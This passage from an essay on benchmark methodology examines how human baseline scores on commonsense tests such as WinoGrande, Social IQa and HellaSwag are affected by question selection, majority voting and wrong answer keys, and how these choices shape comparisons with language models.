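Some human scores are calculated without a separate answer key. Declerck and colleagues report that for SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, the developers treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as correct. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimates people, since the answer came from an arbitrary worker.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) scores each person on two measures. The consensus score *C* is the share of statements on which the person's own rating matches the majority's. The awareness score *A* is the share on which they correctly predict what most people will say. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(*CA*), so someone with a consensus score of 90% and an awareness score of 80% gets 84.9%.

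These scores measure how typical a person's answers are. Someone who knows that a popular belief is false loses points for saying so, but would gain points on a test with an accurate answer key. The scores therefore don't belong in the same table as accuracies on WSC, even though both are percentages and concern common sense.

### One person or a vote

The right rule for combining answers depends on what the score is for. Individual accuracy is the most relevant measure of whether questions are easy for ordinary people, and the lowest individual scores are useful too. In *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in over 100 languages, the fifteen people with available results averaged 95.1%, and none scored below 91%. For some languages, these scores measured agreement with another person's answers. These results are better evidence that the questions are easy than a high score by vote would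 be, since a vote-based score can be high even when one person struggled.

A vote is more useful for estimating how much a machine's score can still improve. If five people together score 98%, a machine can probably reach at least 98% on the same questions, so one that scores 93% probably still has room to improve. Zellers and colleagues think the highest achievable score on SWAG is probably above 88%, because five workers together beat the expert.

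It is less obvious whether to compare a machine that answers each question once with one person or with a vote among several. The best argument for a vote is that many human mistakes come from boredom or a misplaced click and have little to do with common sense. Machines don't get bored, so it makes sense to remove these mistakes if the aim is to compare what people and machines understand.

A majority vote corrects not only slips but also real misunderstandings that most of the group don't share. This gives people help that the machine doesn't get, although machines also benefit when their answers are combined. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines how well language models agree with people who label the same texts. Single models generally agreed better with a majority of three people than with individual people, and a majority of several models agreed better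 with individual people than the average model did.

A machine that answers once should mainly be compared with the accuracy of individual people, and a vote of people with a vote of the same number of machine answers. The second comparison still isn't perfectly even, because five answers from one model are likely to share more mistakes than answers from five different people. Using five different models instead would no longer measure a single machine.

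The method of combining answers would have mattered in the 2016 contest, where a system had to score at least 90% and come within five points of people. The pass mark would have been 90% using the individual accuracy of 92.5% on the schemas, and 93.3% using a vote of all nine people.

Researchers don't have to settle on one rule for combining answers if they publish every person's answer to every question. Declerck and colleagues recommend this, partly because it lets others recalculate the human score using a different measure.

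## How the choice of questions changes the human score

Test makers usually drop some questions before they publish a test. They often drop the ones that people got wrong, which raises the human score on the rest. Even when researchers publish every answer to the remaining questions, readers can't recalculate the score for the original set.

Suppose a test maker has 1,000 two-choice questions. On 800 of them, the answer is clear and each person is right 95% of the time. The other 200 are so vague that people can only guess. Three people answer each question, and the test maker keeps a question if at least two choose the keyed answer. This happens for 99.3% of the clear questions and half of the vague ones, so about 794 clear and 100 vague questions remain.

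The majority-vote accuracy now depends on which questions and answers the test maker uses:

- On all 1,000 questions, it is 89.4%.
- On the 894 remaining questions, three new people would score 93.8%.
- On the same 894 questions, the original three people score 100%, because the test maker kept only the questions that they got right.

The rise from 89.4% to 93.8% is real in the sense that the remaining questions are clearer, so anyone would score higher on them. The other 6.2 points, from 93.8% to 100%, are luck. Most of them come from the 100 vague questions that stayed in because two or three people happened to guess right, and those guesses then count as correct answers. Selecting questions therefore raises the human score most when the same answers are used to select the questions and to score the people.

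### The 60 contest questions

Davis and colleagues picked 60 of the 108 PDPs for the 2016 contest. Human answers scored 90.9% on all 108 questions, and the same answers score 96.75% on those 60. The organisers themselves said the higher figure isn't a statistically sound measure.

For each of the 60 questions the organisers chose, at least 16 of the 19 people had given the intended answer. The organisers left out all 23 questions on which fewer people had done so. Choosing the 60 questions with the highest scores would have given a human score of 98.4%, but they left out nine questions that had no wrong answers. They had other aims, including a limit of three questions about any single text, while some texts in the original collection had five.

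Choosing schemas for the second round was harder, because the organisers wanted to pick one half of each at random and so needed people to give the intended answer to both halves. They chose 60 of the 89 schemas. On 38 of these, all nine people in each group had given the intended answer. On another 21, one person had missed one of the halves, and on the remaining schema, each half was missed by one person.

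The published counts are enough to calculate people's scores on the questions the organisers left out, and to estimate how new people would score on the ones they kept. The schema figures count both halves of each schema.

| | All questions | Kept | Left out | Estimate for new people on the kept questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDPs | 90.9% | 96.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| Schemas | 92.5% | 97.9% | 81.4% | 95.6% |

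The estimate depends on why some questions had higher scores than others. If the only reason was that some are easier, new people would score 96.8% on the chosen PDPs too. If the only reason was luck, they would fall back to 90.9%. With 19 people per question, luck should account for about 39% of the variation in the PDP scores, which leaves 61% for real differences between questions. The expected score is therefore

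90.9 + 0.61 × (96.8 − 90.9) = 94.5

So if new people answered the selected questions, about 3.6 of the 5.9 points that the organisers' selection added would probably remain. For the schemas, the share that would remain is slightly lower, at 57%, because nine people's answers are a less reliable guide to a question's difficulty than 19 people's.

The difference matters because the contest required a machine to score at least 90% and no more than five points below the human score. A machine would have needed 91.75% on the PDPs with a human score of 96.75%, but only 90% with a human score of 94.5%.

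### Questions that had already passed a vote

WinoGrande's human score of 94.0% also comes from selected questions. Three workers checked each of the 77,000 candidate questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept a question only if most of the workers chose the keyed answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the question could not be answered from the few words around the pronoun alone.

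Only 68% of the 77,000 crowd-written questions passed, or about 53,000. The paper doesn't report how many failed each condition, so it isn't clear how often the majority chose the wrong answer. The 94.0% human score covers only questions that other people had already approved, and people would almost certainly do worse on the full set.

The team didn't calculate the 94.0% human score from the votes it had used to select the questions. Every accepted question had a correct majority in those votes, so the score would have been exactly 100%. The 94.0% must therefore include new answers, and 6% of the test questions passed one majority vote and failed another. The paper doesn't say whether the team excluded workers who had already seen the same questions during validation, so some of the new answers may have come from them.

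### Removing what a simple classifier can guess

After validation, the team removed questions that a program could answer from statistical patterns. This is called adversarial filtering, and the team's version of it, AFLITE, works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. The team used 6,000 questions for this step and discarded them, which left 47,000.
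2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions, and let each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. Score each question by the share of these predictions that match the answer key.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75%.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

The filter left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000. In one question that it removed, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A classifier can answer this by matching the thing the monkey likes with the positive word "exciting". People presumably find the question very easy too, so the filter may well have removed some of the questions on which they would have scored highest.

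Filtering can also concentrate flawed questions. If a question's answer key is wrong, a classifier that has learned the usual patterns will tend to disagree with it, so the question looks difficult and stays in. If 2% of the 47,000 questions, or 940, were flawed and the filter removed none of them, they would make up 7.7% of the final 12,282. If people score 96% on sound questions and 50% on flawed ones, filtering would then lower the human score from 95.1% to 92.5%. This is the worst case, because the answer keys of some flawed questions will match the classifiers' predictions by chance, and the filter will remove those questions.

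There is some evidence of this effect in other tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applies the AFLITE filter to SNLI and MNLI, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the filter used a stronger model, it selected questions on which human annotators had agreed less. The paper warns that AFLITE may be selecting questions that are ambiguous or have unreliable labels.

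Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They report that filtering SNLI lowered a model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while human performance "still remains high". In an artificial dataset, the filter, AFLITE, also removed most of the examples they had deliberately mislabelled. But those examples came from the part of the data to which the researchers had added artificial clues, which may have made even the wrong labels easy to predict. A careless mistake in a real answer key usually comes with no such clue, so the filter would be less likely to remove it.

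### 90.8% in July and 94.0% in November

The WinoGrande paper reported two human scores within four months. The first version, from July 2019, used BERT to filter questions and reported 90.8% on a test set of 4,279 questions. The November version used RoBERTa, a stronger model, and reported 94.0% on 1,767 questions.

The 3.2-point gap between the two scores is unlikely to be due to chance. With this many questions, its standard error is about 0.7 points, so the gap is more than four standard errors. People also scored 94.1% on a separate set of 1,267 questions in the November version.

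The new filter is the most obvious change, but it may not explain the higher human score. If WinoGrande behaved like SNLI and MNLI, a stronger filter would have left questions that people agree on less, and the human score would have fallen. Either that pattern doesn't hold for questions that have already passed validation by three workers, or something else outweighed the filter's effect, which could have been stricter validation or more careful workers.

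However, the score could have risen without the workers improving. Suppose that all 1,767 questions had been in the July test set and that people had given the same answers both times. If they had averaged 88.5% on the 2,512 questions that were dropped, the score would have risen from 90.8% to 94.0%. This is only an illustration, because the two test sets may overlap much less.

Separating these causes would require one group of workers to answer questions from both test sets, and the team hasn't reported such a comparison. The papers show that people did better on the November questions, but they don't show why. Reports should always quote a human score with the version of the test it belongs to. A model that scores 92% is above the July human score and below the November one, but only one of those human scores can be for the questions the model answered.

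### Three out of four people

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a recent test from Google DeepMind, makes the selection effect unusually easy to see because it reports human scores from before and after selection. The test collects elementary tasks that AI models sometimes fail, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Just four of its 136 task families cover commonsense and physical reasoning. Each family consists of an original task and three variants, and people answered only the originals.

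The developers began with 315 candidate tasks and had four people solve each one without a calculator, web search or AI. Single people were right 80.3% of the time. The developers then selected tasks in two steps:

- They kept a task only if at least three of the four people had solved it, which left 251.
- They checked the remaining families for unclear wording, wrong answers in the key, faulty variants and grading problems, which left 136.

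On the 136 remaining tasks, the same people's answers were right 90.8% of the time. The whole increase of 10.5 points came from the three-out-of-four rule, which used the same answers to select the tasks and to score the people. All four people had solved about 159 of the candidate tasks, and exactly three had solved another 92, which gives 912 correct answers out of 1,004, or 90.8%. The quality check then removed 115 families without changing that percentage.

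Part of the increase must be luck, and its rough size can be estimated from the published counts by using three of the four people to choose the tasks and only the fourth to measure accuracy. All four people were right on 86 of the final tasks, and exactly three were right on 50. Any of the four can serve as the fourth person, so each of the 86 tasks gives four cases in which the other three were right and the fourth was too. Each of the 50 gives only one case in which the other three were right, and in that case the fourth was wrong. So when three people had all solved a task, the fourth had solved it in 344 of 394 cases, or 87.3%.

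That is 3.5 points below the published figure, even though requiring three out of three is stricter than requiring three out of four. Under the rule the developers used, new people would probably score around 85%, which would remove about half of the increase.

The three-out-of-four rule also seems to have removed hard tasks more than bad ones. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the candidate tasks to people's mistakes rather than flaws in the tasks. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Dropping such a task makes sense for a test of things that people find easy. But the 90.8% then partly reflects the decision to include only tasks that people had solved, so it isn't independent evidence that the tasks are easy.

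The selection also changed the mix of tasks. Three of the original 23 categories, including date calculations, have no tasks left. Because every candidate task had to be one that at least one of five AI models failed, the selection favoured tasks that are hard for AI models as well as easy for people.

### Revising questions after people have answered them

The human score of 95.1% for *Global PIQA* comes from informal checks in 12 language varieties. The developers later revised questions on which people had disagreed with the answer key, so the published score describes an earlier version of those questions. If the people were right about half of the disagreements and the developers corrected the key accordingly, the same answers would now score about 97.5%. But this would be another score based on answers that had helped determine the key.

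The choice of languages may have pushed the score in the other direction. The non-parallel part of the benchmark, where these checks took place, covers 136 language varieties, and most of the human results come from teams that chose to test people. The developers acknowledge that these teams may also have written better questions. They arranged the Mandarin check themselves because some models had scored surprisingly low. A native speaker got 95% on the version in simplified characters and 93% on the one in traditional characters. These scores suggest that the bias isn't large, although they come from only one person and one language.

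The questions had more serious problems in some languages without a human score. In a later review, authors found that 22 of the 100 Malayalam questions made no sense and replaced them. Across the benchmark, they changed 7.3% of the questions in the original language. The developers conclude that human accuracy is probably at least 90% and could be as high as 95%.

### Why dropping questions can still be right

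Test makers still have good reason to remove questions without an obvious answer, because doing so makes the test better at measuring what it is meant to measure. Removing them doesn't in itself make the comparison with machines unfair, as long as people and machines answer the same final set.

The comparison with machines becomes unfair when the human score also includes lucky guesses that helped decide which questions were kept. A machine that takes the final test has no such advantage, because its answers were not used to choose the questions.

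Test makers can also remove too much disagreement. Some questions divide people because they are badly written, and others because reasonable people read a situation differently. Dropping both kinds makes the test overstate how much people agree about common sense. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* proposes keeping questions with low agreement, collecting more answers to them, and testing whether models can predict how the answers are distributed. This is a good idea for some purposes, but it needs many more people per question and no longer gives a simple accuracy score.

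### A new group for the final questions

The simplest remedy is to finalize the questions and answer key, then test people who haven't seen any of the questions. Their score still benefits from the clearer questions, as it should, but not from lucky answers given by the people who helped choose the questions.

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *BBQ*, a test of social stereotypes. They kept questions only if at least four of five people had agreed with the answer key, then collected new answers to 300 questions from the final set. Individuals scored 95.7%, and a majority vote scored 99.7%. It isn't clear whether any of the people who gave the new answers had also taken part in the selection. If so, they might have remembered some questions, though that would be a smaller problem than reusing their earlier answers.

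A random sample of questions is enough to estimate human accuracy, even on a very large test. BBQ has 58,492 questions, but if people answer 300 chosen at random and score about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 points either way. That is precise enough to show that a test is easy for people, but not to tell whether a machine scores one point above or below them.

Researchers who can't recruit a new group can divide their existing participants. Davis and colleagues, for example, could have chosen the PDPs using ten of their 19 participants and scored the other nine on the result. Swapping the two groups and averaging the scores would have used everyone's answers without scoring anyone on questions their own answers had helped choose. But ten people's answers identify bad questions less reliably than 19 people's do.

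It would also help to publish the human score for all candidate questions, as Kelly and colleagues did, along with the number of questions dropped for each reason. Readers could then see whether a score of 94% was measured after nearly every question was kept or after a third were dropped.

A new group will probably find a few more bad questions. If the test makers remove those too and recalculate the score from the same answers, they will have the same problem again. They can instead recruit another group, or publish the score for the unchanged set and note which questions look doubtful.

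## When people disagree with the answer key

Human accuracy is the share of people's answers that match a key written by other people. When a person and the key disagree, the disagreement counts as a human mistake, even if the key is wrong or the question has two good answers. Testing a new group on the final questions doesn't fix this, because the new group will lose points on the same bad questions.

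### What a wrong key costs

Suppose that a share *e* of the keys on a two-choice test are wrong, and that people find the truly right answer with probability *a*. They match the key when they are right and the key is right, or when they are wrong and the key is wrong too. Their observed accuracy is therefore

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If people answer 98% of questions correctly but 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, they score 93.2%. Their error rate appears to be 6.8% instead of 2%.

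Vague questions lower scores about half as much as wrong keys do. People with a true accuracy of 98% would score 95.6% if all the keys were right but 5% of the questions had no clear answer and people split evenly on them. A majority vote doesn't correct for wrong keys. A vote of three would raise these people's true accuracy to 99.9%, but with 5% of the keys wrong, their score would rise only to 94.9%, because it can't go much above the share of keys that are right.

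The same formula gives true accuracy as (*s* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), where *s* is the observed score and *e* is the share of wrong keys. For WinoGrande's 94.0%, true accuracy would be 95.8% if 2% of the keys were wrong, 98.9% if 5% were, and 100% if 6% were. Six percent seems high for questions that had already passed a vote of three workers, so some of the misses are probably real mistakes, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

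### Who decides the right answer

Whoever writes a Winograd schema decides the answer. Larger tests leave this to crowd workers, under rules that vary widely in strictness.

For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) gave workers an answer and had them write a question for it, with four wrong options. Two other workers then tried each question, and it stayed in the test if at least one chose the keyed answer. This rule is more lenient than WinoGrande's, which requires two out of three. If only 20% of people would choose the keyed answer, a question would pass 36% of the time under the CommonsenseQA rule and about 10% of the time under WinoGrande's.

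People scored 88.9% on CommonsenseQA, based on majority votes of five workers on 100 random questions. The workers took no qualification test. (No whole number of right answers out of 100 gives 88.9%, but 88 out of 99 does, so perhaps one question was left out because of a tie.)

In *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) set the answer key by majority vote. Their test, usually written Social IQa, has 37,588 questions about everyday social situations, each with three options. In one, Alex spills the food she has just prepared on the floor, and the reader has to choose whether she will want to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. Three workers answered each question. For the development and test sets, which researchers use to measure accuracy, the team added a second round with five workers. The team dropped questions without a majority.

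Workers wrote some of the wrong answers as correct answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand. These answers sound as natural as the right one, which makes the test harder for programs. But they are also sensible things to say about the situation, which may have caused disputes.

### Four human scores for Social IQa

Social IQa is a good test case because three teams have measured people on it.

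| Source | Human accuracy | Questions | People per question | What counts as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sap and colleagues, development set | 86.9% | 900 | 3 | Not stated |
| Sap and colleagues, test set | 84.4% | 900 | 3 | Not stated |
| Palta and colleagues | 89.1% | 115 | 5 or 10 | The majority's choice |
| Ying and colleagues | 68% | 30 | About 6 | Each person's highest-rated answer |

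For the two original scores, three new workers answered each question. Sap and colleagues don't say whether they took a majority vote or averaged the individual answers, and the percentages are consistent with either method. The 2.5-point difference between the two sets has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it may well be due to chance.

The third score comes from *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024). It is based on 115 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 94%. Both of the original scores fall within that range, so the three results are compatible, and only the 68% score needs a special explanation.

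### Rating each answer on its own

Palta and colleagues mainly wanted to check the answer keys. They drew 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA and gave people two tasks. In the first, a person saw a question with just one of its answers and rated that answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each of the 1,000 answers got five ratings, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. In the second task, people saw all the options and picked the best. Five people did this for each question, and five more were added if the leading answer wasn't at least two votes ahead.

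The participants came from Prolific. They lived in the US, spoke English as their primary language and held at least an undergraduate degree, so poor English is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

On 28 of the 125 questions from each test (22.4%), the answer with the highest average rating wasn't the keyed one. The rate was the same for both tests even though Social IQa's keys had passed a vote and CommonsenseQA's needed the support of only one worker. People may find it harder to agree on social situations, which would cancel out the benefit of the stricter rule.

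When people saw all the options, the majority matched the key much more often, though less so on the disputed questions:

| | All questions | Disputed | Undisputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social IQa | 89.1% | 71.2% | 94.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 87.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |

(These percentages fit 115 questions per test, with half a point for ties. The other ten were probably the examples that the researchers put in the language models' prompts.)

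On most of the disputed questions, people who could compare the options still chose the keyed answer, so 22.4% is too high an estimate of the share of mistaken keys. The majority went against the key on about 11% of the Social IQa questions and 13% of the CommonsenseQA questions, and these figures are better upper estimates.

The ratings are also noisy. In one Social IQa question, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and the reader has to say how Ash will feel. "Proud" got an average rating of 4.8 and "relieved" got 4.2, but the key doesn't accept "proud". Four of the five people who rated "relieved" gave it a 4 or 5, and one gave it a 2. If that person had given it a 5, the two answers would have tied.

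This seems to be typical. Across all the Social IQa questions, the keyed answer's average rating was only 0.12 points below that of the top-rated answer. The difference is zero wherever the key and the ratings agree, so it must average about half a point (0.12/0.224) on the 22.4% of questions where they disagree. With five raters per answer, two or three slightly different ratings could produce that gap.

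Still, many of the disputed questions are bad. Palta and colleagues read all 56 and found that most were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. One CommonsenseQA item asks what a person would need to do if their captain dies at sea, and offers "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew". A Social IQa item asks what Skylar needs to do before going back to check the stove, and two of the three options are "anxious" and "good". The researchers also read an equal number of undisputed questions and found no prominent issue with the vast majority. They don't say whether they knew which group each question came from. If they did, they may have found more problems in the disputed questions because they expected to.

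A few disputed questions can account for the entire gap between a model's score and people's. Yi 34B, one of the language models in the study, scored 87.0% on Social IQa, 2.1 points below people. Without the 26 questions whose answer keys were in doubt, both scored 94.4%.

### Winograd schemas have fewer disputes

People disagree with the answer keys for Winograd schemas much less often. In the New York tests, most people rejected the intended answer on three of 178 schema halves (1.7%) and on none of the 108 PDPs. In the later crowd test of all 285 WSC sentences, the majority disagreed with the key on six (2.1%). By this measure, disagreement with the key is at least five times as common on Social IQa.

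It is even possible to work out how much these bad questions cost the people in New York. On the three disputed halves, 11 of 27 answers matched the key. If the key was wrong on all three and the makers had reversed it, 16 at most would have matched. Individual accuracy on the schemas would have risen from 92.5% to 92.8%. So wrong keys explain very little of the gap between these people and a perfect score. Most of their misses were scattered over questions that the rest of the group got right. (Vague questions could account for some of these, as they did for some of the altered schemas that linguistics students reviewed.)

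### Why sliders gave 68%

For *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying and colleagues tested 117 Prolific participants on 30 questions from each of nine tests. The tests cover topics such as irony, dark humour, moral judgement and what other people believe. Human accuracy averaged 69.7% across the nine tests and ranged from 45% to 88%. On Social IQa it was 68%.

The paper presents these results as evidence that some published keys don't reflect how most people respond, which is true of some questions. For example, one test asks whether remarks are supportive, and its key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive. But people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

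But the 68% on Social IQa isn't directly comparable with the other scores, for several reasons.

The first difference between the studies is the scoring rule. Palta and colleagues took a majority vote, while Ying and colleagues counted each person's answer separately. Individual scores in the Palta study can be estimated from how much people agreed with each other. Their agreement on Social IQa, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming the three options were equally common, two people picked the same answer about 77% of the time. A typical person would then have agreed with the majority on about 85% of the questions and with the key on roughly 80%. This rough estimate suggests that the majority vote accounts for nearly half of the 21-point gap.

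The sliders probably account for much of the rest. Participants rated their agreement with each of the three options on a slider rather than choosing one. After each rating, they set another slider for their confidence, so a single question took six settings. An answer counted as correct if the keyed option had the highest agreement rating.

Treating a person's highest-rated option as their answer works badly when several options are good. In one question, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the reader has to say why. The options are "Be safe", "Was afraid of criminals" and "Secure", and the correct answer in the key is the second. Most people rated all three as highly likely. Someone who gives the first option 92 and the second 90 counts as wrong, though they may have considered both equally likely. The appendix has no rule for ties, which must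 happen when people push two sliders to the end. Rating how far one agrees with an option also isn't quite the same as choosing the best one. "Be safe" is a reasonable account of what Jan wanted, but a person who had to choose might notice that the second option repeats the reason given in the question.

If small slider movements in effect chose at random between the two options on a quarter of the questions, a person who would otherwise match the key 85% of the time would score about 76%.

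Chance also matters more here because there were only 30 questions. If the 180 trials on Social IQa were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. If everyone answered each question the same way, it would be about 17 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so an unlucky draw of questions could explain several points of the difference, though probably not all of it.

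Finally, the participants may have differed. Palta and colleagues required participants to have a degree and speak English as their primary language, while Ying and colleagues mention no such requirements.

The 68% figure does show that many people see more than one option as a good answer, which a forced choice hides. It isn't good evidence that a third of Social IQa's keyed answers are wrong, or that people do much worse on the test than its makers reported.

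The average of 69.7% also needs careful reading, because it gives equal weight to tests with two, three and four options. It includes the 45% on the test of supportive remarks. People did better than guessing on that test, although the paper describes their score as below the chance level of 50%. The test sorted answers into three categories, so by the paper's own method the chance level should be 33%.

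### HellaSwag and its machine-written endings

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) takes its passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The keyed answer is whatever came next in the source, so nobody had to judge which answer was right. A language model wrote the three wrong endings, and a filter kept those that another model could not easily distinguish from real ones.

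A key like this is always right about what came next, but a machine-written ending may be just as plausible. At first, people scored only 60% on the video captions. The researchers then showed workers each passage with six endings, replaced the machine-written ones that seemed realistic, and kept the passages with the highest agreement. After that, people scored 94%. Most of the rise must come from replacing endings and selecting passages, because people were still reading video captions. On the final test set, which also includes the easier WikiHow passages, the majority vote of five workers matched the key 95.6% of the time.

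In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit all 10,042 questions in the validation set. The table compares some of the audit's findings with the original human misses on the same set.

| | All | Video captions | WikiHow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another answer is better than the keyed one | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Several answers are equally good | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
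| Human votes that missed the key in 2019 | 4.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

These numbers are fairly consistent, since people missed more on the video captions, where Gemini also found more doubtful questions. If votes always missed the key on the first kind of question and half the time on the second, doubtful questions alone would produce a miss rate of 5.1%, slightly above the actual 4.3%. Taken at face value, the audit could therefore account for all the misses without any real human mistakes.

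But the count of questions with several good answers is unreliable. Two people checked 100 of the questions, and their lists of equally good alternatives hardly overlapped with Gemini's or with each other's, so Chizhov and colleagues left those lists out of their further analysis. The figure for better answers may be too low, because seeing the keyed answer while reviewing each question could have biased Gemini toward accepting it. The two people also agreed with each other on the best answer only 86% of the time.

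Estimates of how many questions are faulty also depend on what counts as a fault. Chizhov and colleagues cite a 2023 blog post by Edwin Chen, who found errors in 36% of the 300 HellaSwag questions he looked at. Many faults don't lower human scores. In the audit, 68.6% of the questions had bad grammar or typos in the wrong endings, and one wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. People can reject that without any common sense about cars, so they can score 95.6% even on a badly made test.

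### Noise or real differences

Researchers disagree about what to do when people choose different answers. Some treat the disagreement as noise. *Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing* (2022) holds that commonsense facts are by definition unambiguous and widely known. On this view, a question that divides people is badly written or isn't about common sense, and test makers should fix or drop it. The Aunt Edna rule for Winograd schemas is based on the same idea.

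Leaving out questions that people disagree on is a sensible way to build a test, but a high human score on the remaining questions can't show that common sense is widely shared.

The other view is that common sense varies from person to person, so a single answer key misrepresents it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts proposed a way to measure this in 2024, and Nguyen, Watts and Whiting apply it to language models in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. The data come from 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk, who each rated 50 statements from a set of 4,407. For each statement, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

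The researchers also score each statement on how commonsensical it is. The score is the geometric mean of two percentages. The first is twice the distance between the percentage of people who agree and an even split, and the second is the percentage who correctly predict the majority's answer. For example, 19 of 22 people (86.4%) agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, so the first percentage is 2 × (86.4 − 50), or about 73%. Of the same 22 people, 21 (95%) expected others to agree, which gives the statement a score of 83%. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its first percentage is just 14%.

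When the researchers split the 2,046 people into two random halves and scored every statement in each half, the scores had a correlation of only 0.60. They take this as a sign of how much human beliefs vary, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because random halves of one group differ only by chance and each half had just 11 or 12 people per statement. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that a correlation of *r* would become *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) with *k* times as many people, so ten times as many would raise 0.60 to 0.94. The better evidence for real differences is that people split on so many of the statements.

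The language models' individual scores are odd if they measure common sense as people usually understand it. Of 35 models, 25 scored lower than the median person. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third of people, while Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller and older model, did about as well as GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus lost points for disagreeing with the statement about showing up, as nine of 21 people did, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. It is hard to see why more common sense should make a model agree with the majority about a saying.

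About two thirds of the 4,407 statements are opinions rather than facts, and about two thirds concern the social rather than the physical world. Facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average, and statements about the physical world also scored higher than social ones. The finding that common sense is only partly shared therefore applies better to Social IQa than to the Winograd schema about a trophy and a suitcase.

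One way to test whether disagreement is noise or reflects real differences is to ask people the same question again a month later. They will often change their answers if it is noise, but if the differences are real, they will mostly repeat their answers and go on disagreeing with each other. None of these studies reports asking the same people twice. The closest evidence is from Ying and colleagues, whose participants sometimes split between the two ends of the scale, with high confidence on both sides. They split this way on whether the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic. That looks more like a difference in how people understand irony than like carelessness, although confident people may also have misread the question.

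### Alternatives to a single answer

Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a machine's answers with the whole distribution of human answers. If 60% of people choose one option and 40% another, a machine that always chooses the majority option isn't very human-like. This comparison suits questions about morals or humour. But if nine people choose the trophy on a Winograd schema and one chooses the suitcase, it would be strange to want a machine to choose the suitcase a tenth of the time.

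Another option is to let the key accept several answers. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) give the example of a fox that walks from the city into the forest. It could be looking for its natural habitat or for shelter from disturbances, but only one of these could be correct under a normal key. They used a language model to write several good and bad answers to 4,999 CommonsenseQA questions, then combined pairs of answers into options such as "local events AND social venues" or "NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks".

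Two people checked the single answers for 250 questions, stating both what they believed and what they thought others would say. They agreed with each other well. But an option with two parts needs two correct judgements, and the key also has to be right about the competing options, so mistakes add up. After the check, the key was right for 96.4% of the OR questions but only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR questions. People scored 70% on the NEITHER/NOR questions. This is weak evidence because they answered only ten, but even someone who made no mistakes would score only about 74% against that key.

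## Comparing a machine's score with the human score

In 2019, RoBERTa scored 90.1% on WSC after training on WinoGrande. How close that is to human accuracy depends on the human baseline and the measure used. One measure is the fraction of the gap between chance and human accuracy that the machine has closed, (*m* − *c*)/(*h* − *c*), where *m* is the machine's accuracy, *h* is human accuracy and *c* is the chance level. Another is the machine's error rate divided by the human error rate, (1 − *m*)/(1 − *h*).

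| Human baseline on WSC | Gap | Distance covered from 50% | RoBERTa's errors per human error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92.1% (Bender) | 2.0 points | 95% | 1.25 |
| 96.5% (WinoGrande workers) | 6.4 points | 86% | 2.8 |

RoBERTa scores almost as high as Bender's workers but makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the WinoGrande team's workers. The choice of human score changes the error ratio more than the gap in points because both human scores are close to 100%, where a few points make a large difference to the number of errors.

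The ratio of machine errors to human errors can change even when the people and their answers stay the same. The crowd workers whom Abdou and colleagues tested scored 97.9% by majority vote, so RoBERTa made 4.7 times as many errors as the vote. Individually, the same workers scored between 92.0% and 93.5%, which lowers the ratio to between 1.2 and 1.5.

RoBERTa's score is uncertain too. It got 246 of 273 questions right, which gives a Wilson interval from 86.0% to 93.1%. Bender's human baseline of 92.1% is inside that range, so comparing RoBERTa with it can't show that the model was worse than people. The 96.5% baseline is well above the range.

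Bender's baseline is the better comparison because RoBERTa answered each question once, as did each of Bender's workers, while the 96.5% may come from a vote. So RoBERTa was probably close to a typical crowd worker on these questions, though well below what a small group of careful people can score.

### Why SuperGLUE's 100% doesn't belong in the table

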